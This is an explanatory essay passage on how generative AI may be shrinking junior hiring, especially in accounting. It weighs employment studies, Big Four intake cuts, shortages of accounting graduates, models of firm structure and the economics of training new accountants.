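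These falls are relative to employment in other jobs, so they can be larger than the actual fall in exposed jobs. If a group of firms has 6% fewer young people in exposed jobs and 8% more in other jobs, the ratio between the two drops 13% (0.94 / 1.08 = 0.87).

The 13% figure pools many occupations, from software development to customer service. Accountants score high on measures of exposure to AI, but the figure is not an estimate for them. The best-known fall was among young software developers, whose employment dropped nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Their employers had hired unusually fast during the pandemic.

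Critics of the study point to that boom and to interest rates. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by July 2023. The study compares workers inside the same firm, which removes anything that affects all the firm's jobs equally, but higher rates may have hit software projects and deals harder than other work. Job advertisements in many exposed occupations were also falling before most employers used generative AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms and computing jobs, which weakens the objection about the boom more than the one about interest rates.

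Interest rates are a weaker explanation for the pattern across occupations. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports, in its summary of the evidence, that the falls were concentrated where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and were much smaller where they use it to help with the work. The paper also describes research by Hosseini and Lichtinger that identifies which firms adopted generative AI. Within six quarters, adopting firms had cut junior employment by roughly 9% to 10%, mainly by hiring fewer people, while senior employment barely changed. However, firms choose whether to adopt, and those already planning to slow their graduate hiring may be more interested in AI. The earlier research on audit offices has the same weakness.

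A cruder comparison also shows weaker employment growth in jobs exposed to AI. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau flagged as exposed to AI fell 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8%. That one-point gap is about 100,000 jobs out of 10 million. Customer service representatives and certain secretaries and salespeople had the largest losses.

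### People who were never hired

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies careers and job advertisements, reached a similar conclusion about white-collar work as a whole. Its November 2026 report with RAISE US, covered by Axios, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. The report attributes the gap to employers hiring fewer people, not to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

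Estimates of missing jobs depend on the trend they assume. The same method finds more jobs than expected at accounting firms. Employment there, including the self-employed, grew about 1.3% a year from 2012 to 2019. At that rate it would have reached about 1,267,000 in 2024, but it was 1,315,900, about 50,000 higher. There could still be a shortfall among young accountants if older people filled the extra jobs.

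Announcements by the largest accounting firms suggest that they are hiring fewer entry-level staff. Business Insider reported in August 2025 that PwC's American firm planned to cut its yearly intake of new associates by 32% by 2028, from 3,242 to 2,197. In Britain, newspapers reported that all of the Big Four took on fewer graduates in 2024 than in 2023, with cuts ranging from 6% at PwC to 29% at KPMG. PwC's British firm then reduced its entry-level intake from 1,500 to 1,300 in 2025.

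A small fall in the number of staff a firm needs can cause a large cut in recruitment. Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff, 150 of whom leave each year, and replaces them with 150 graduates. If the firm needs 5% fewer people, it hires 100 graduates instead, a cut of a third. It would also hire 100 if it needed as many people as before but only 100 left. PwC gave both technology and unusually low staff turnover as reasons for its plan to cut recruitment in America, so we can't tell from the size of the cut how much each contributed.

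Low turnover is plausible in a slow job market. American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, while unemployment edged down to 4% (Bramwell, 2026, *U.S. Jobs Unexpectedly Decline, Extending Stretch of Choppy Hiring*). When few employers are hiring, fewer people leave their jobs, and their firms have fewer vacancies for graduates.

Offshoring lowers American and British employment figures just as automation does, because a junior job that moves to India drops out of the national count. EY, one of the firms cutting its British graduate intake, increased its worldwide staff in fiscal 2025. The two explanations also overlap, since work already sent abroad is easier to hand to AI.

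### Fewer jobs or fewer accountants?

Firms might also employ fewer young accountants because fewer people want to be accountants. American colleges awarded about 47,000 bachelor's degrees in accounting in the 2021–22 academic year, nearly 8% fewer than the year before, according to the American Institute of CPAs. Deterrents include the CPA licence's 150-hour requirement, which usually means a fifth year of college, and lower pay than in finance.

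Employment in accounting can fall by the same amount whether fewer people want to be accountants or employers want fewer of them, but pay rises in the first case and falls in the second. Suppose that for each 1% rise in pay, employers want 0.5% fewer accountants and 1% more people want to do the work.

| What changes | Effect on jobs | Effect on pay |
|---|---|---|
| 6% fewer people want to be accountants at any given pay | −2% | +4% |
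| Employers want 3% fewer accountants at any given pay | −2% | −2% |
| Both happen at once | −4% | +2% |

*An invented labour market for accountants.*

Jobs fall by 2% in both of the first two rows, so job numbers alone can't distinguish them. In the last row, pay rises although demand has fallen, so a rise in pay doesn't rule out an effect from AI.

The American figures don't fit a general shortage of accountants well. Between 2021 and 2024 the number of accountants rose 9% but their pay fell relative to other workers' pay, and a shortage should have raised their relative pay. The shortage is probably narrower, affecting new graduates and new CPAs, while employers fill many other accounting jobs with people who have neither a recent accounting degree nor a licence. Firms' preference for buying software over raising salaries would also keep pay down.

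The number of accountancy students rose in Britain while it fell globally, according to Umesh's 2026 report. A lack of candidates is therefore unlikely to explain the Big Four's smaller graduate intakes there. Weak consulting demand, offshoring and AI remain possible causes.

### Which juniors does a firm want?

A firm that uses AI may want more skilled or less skilled juniors, depending on what the AI does. Xu and colleagues model a firm in which workers handle routine problems and pass the hard ones up to an expert, as juniors do with managers. In the model, the AI sometimes gives wrong answers that look right, and only someone who knows the subject can spot them. Firms can use the AI to do the work or to help a person do it, at either the junior's or the expert's level.

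| Use of AI | Example in accounting | Juniors the firm wants |
|---|---|---|
| Does the junior's work | It codes payments, and juniors check them | Fewer, with more skill |
| Assists the junior | It suggests how to treat an unusual lease | Less skilled |
| Answers in place of the expert | Juniors ask it before they ask a manager | Less skilled |
| Assists the expert | It summarises the file so a manager can answer faster | Less skilled |

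*The predictions are Xu and colleagues'; the accounting examples are invented.*

In the first case, a junior who can't recognise a wrong entry either lets it through or sends it to a manager, whose time is expensive, so the firm pays for better juniors. In the other three cases, the junior can call on more knowledge than she has, or get help more cheaply, so the firm can hire people who know less. Xu and colleagues conclude that the recent fall in junior jobs reflects firms' choice to automate and is not an inevitable result of the technology.

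The number of juniors each expert can supervise first falls and then rises in all four cases. Suppose a firm handles 1,000 client questions a month. Ten juniors answer most of them and pass 150 hard ones to their manager, who has 150 hours and spends an hour on each. If AI then does much of the routine work, six juniors can check its output and do the rest. The hard questions still take up all of the manager's time, so the manager now supervises six juniors instead of ten.

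Later the AI improves, and the firm hires juniors who know enough to settle more questions themselves. Five juniors now refer only 50 questions a month to their manager, which take a third of the manager's time. One manager could then supervise 15 juniors. But the firm needs 15 only if it has three times as many questions to answer. Otherwise, it will employ fewer managers too.

The other cases lead to the same result in a different way. If a firm with an AI assistant hires less experienced juniors, each might pass 20 questions a month up to a manager instead of 15, and the manager could supervise only seven or eight juniors. Once AI halves the time a manager needs for each answer, the manager can supervise 15. For several years, then, firms may need as many experienced people as ever but fewer beginners. Payroll records since 2022 show that pattern, but the model was built partly to explain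 it, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

### Who pays for training?

A firm can hire fewer, better juniors only if someone has already trained them. Accounting firms have mostly provided this training at their clients' expense, by billing for the routine work through which new graduates learn to spot wrong figures.

Suppose a firm charges the same rates as for the retailer's tax return, $100 an hour for a junior and $200 for a manager. A first-year junior who costs $72,000 and bills 1,200 hours brings in $120,000. A manager gives up 200 billable hours to teach her and correct her work, which costs the firm $40,000, so the firm makes $8,000 on her in the first year. If AI takes over 400 of her billable hours, she brings in $80,000 and the firm loses $32,000.

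A fixed fee doesn't solve the problem. The firm would still collect the $40,000 for the work AI now does, but it would do so whether or not it hired her, so its loss from hiring her is the same.

The firm can recover the $32,000 if she stays long enough. If a trained accountant brings in $20,000 a year more than she costs, that takes about 19 months after her training ends. But her skills are useful to any firm, and a rival that paid nothing to train her can offer a higher salary. She could instead accept lower pay while she learns, but covering the whole loss would mean a starting salary of $40,000, which many graduates with student loans would refuse.

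Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo studied this bargain in their 2017 paper *Relational Knowledge Transfers*. An expert trains a novice who can't pay in cash and works in return. The novice could leave if the expert taught everything at once, so the expert teaches slowly and the apprenticeship lasts longer than it needs to. In their model, the expert profits most by first teaching the novice just enough to produce 1/e, or about 37%, of what a fully trained person could.

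AI threatens the first stage of that plan. If a tool can do, at almost no cost, the work of a novice who is 37% trained, her early work is no longer worth much to the expert. The expert would have to teach her more before she became useful, leaving less to teach her later and so less reason for her to stay. But if AI lets a trained accountant serve more clients, the training is worth more, and novices may accept worse terms to get it.

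The effects of hiring fewer graduates take years to appear. Suppose a firm hires 150 graduates a year and 30 of them become managers six years later. If it hires 100 graduates in 2028 and the same share stay, it will have 20 new managers in 2034. That will be too few if each manager still supervises about as many people as before, but enough if AI has cut the need for managers by a third. The firm has to decide in 2028, before it can know which will be true. It also has a reason to cut too far, because it can hope to hire managers trained elsewhere.

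Changes to American licensing could add to the pressure on firms. Since 2025 a growing number of states have let CPA candidates replace the fifth year of college with a second year of work experience. This should bring more people into the profession, but it makes firms pay for part of the training that candidates used to pay colleges for.

### Faster promotion and practice clients

Some firms expect juniors to start at a higher level. Jenn Kosar, who leads AI assurance at PwC in the United States, told Business Insider in 2025 that new recruits would be doing managers' work within three years, because they would review and supervise what AI produces. A junior who becomes a useful reviewer sooner also repays the cost of her training sooner.

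Senior accountants in Choi and Xie's study questioned the software more than juniors did, and had presumably learned to do so by coding transactions themselves. If a firm promotes people faster without giving them another way to learn to review, its new managers may approve the same mistakes that juniors do.

Juniors could get some of their practice from simulated work. A firm could give them the complete books of an invented company, with errors planted in them, and then show them what they missed. The fictional companies that Benchek and colleagues built to test AI would make good exercises, and trainees would get feedback within hours instead of waiting for a manager's review.

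Clients don't pay for simulation. Two weeks of it a year would cost about $5,200 per junior, including about $3,200 of the junior's pay and ten hours of a manager's time. That is much less than the $32,000 loss in the earlier example, but two weeks of simulation would not replace a whole year of client work, and a simulated file can't teach someone to notice that a client is avoiding a question.

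AI might also help juniors learn faster, as it seemed to do for the law students in Schwarcz's 2026 trial. But that trial covered only a few assignments, and accountants take years to learn which figures to distrust.
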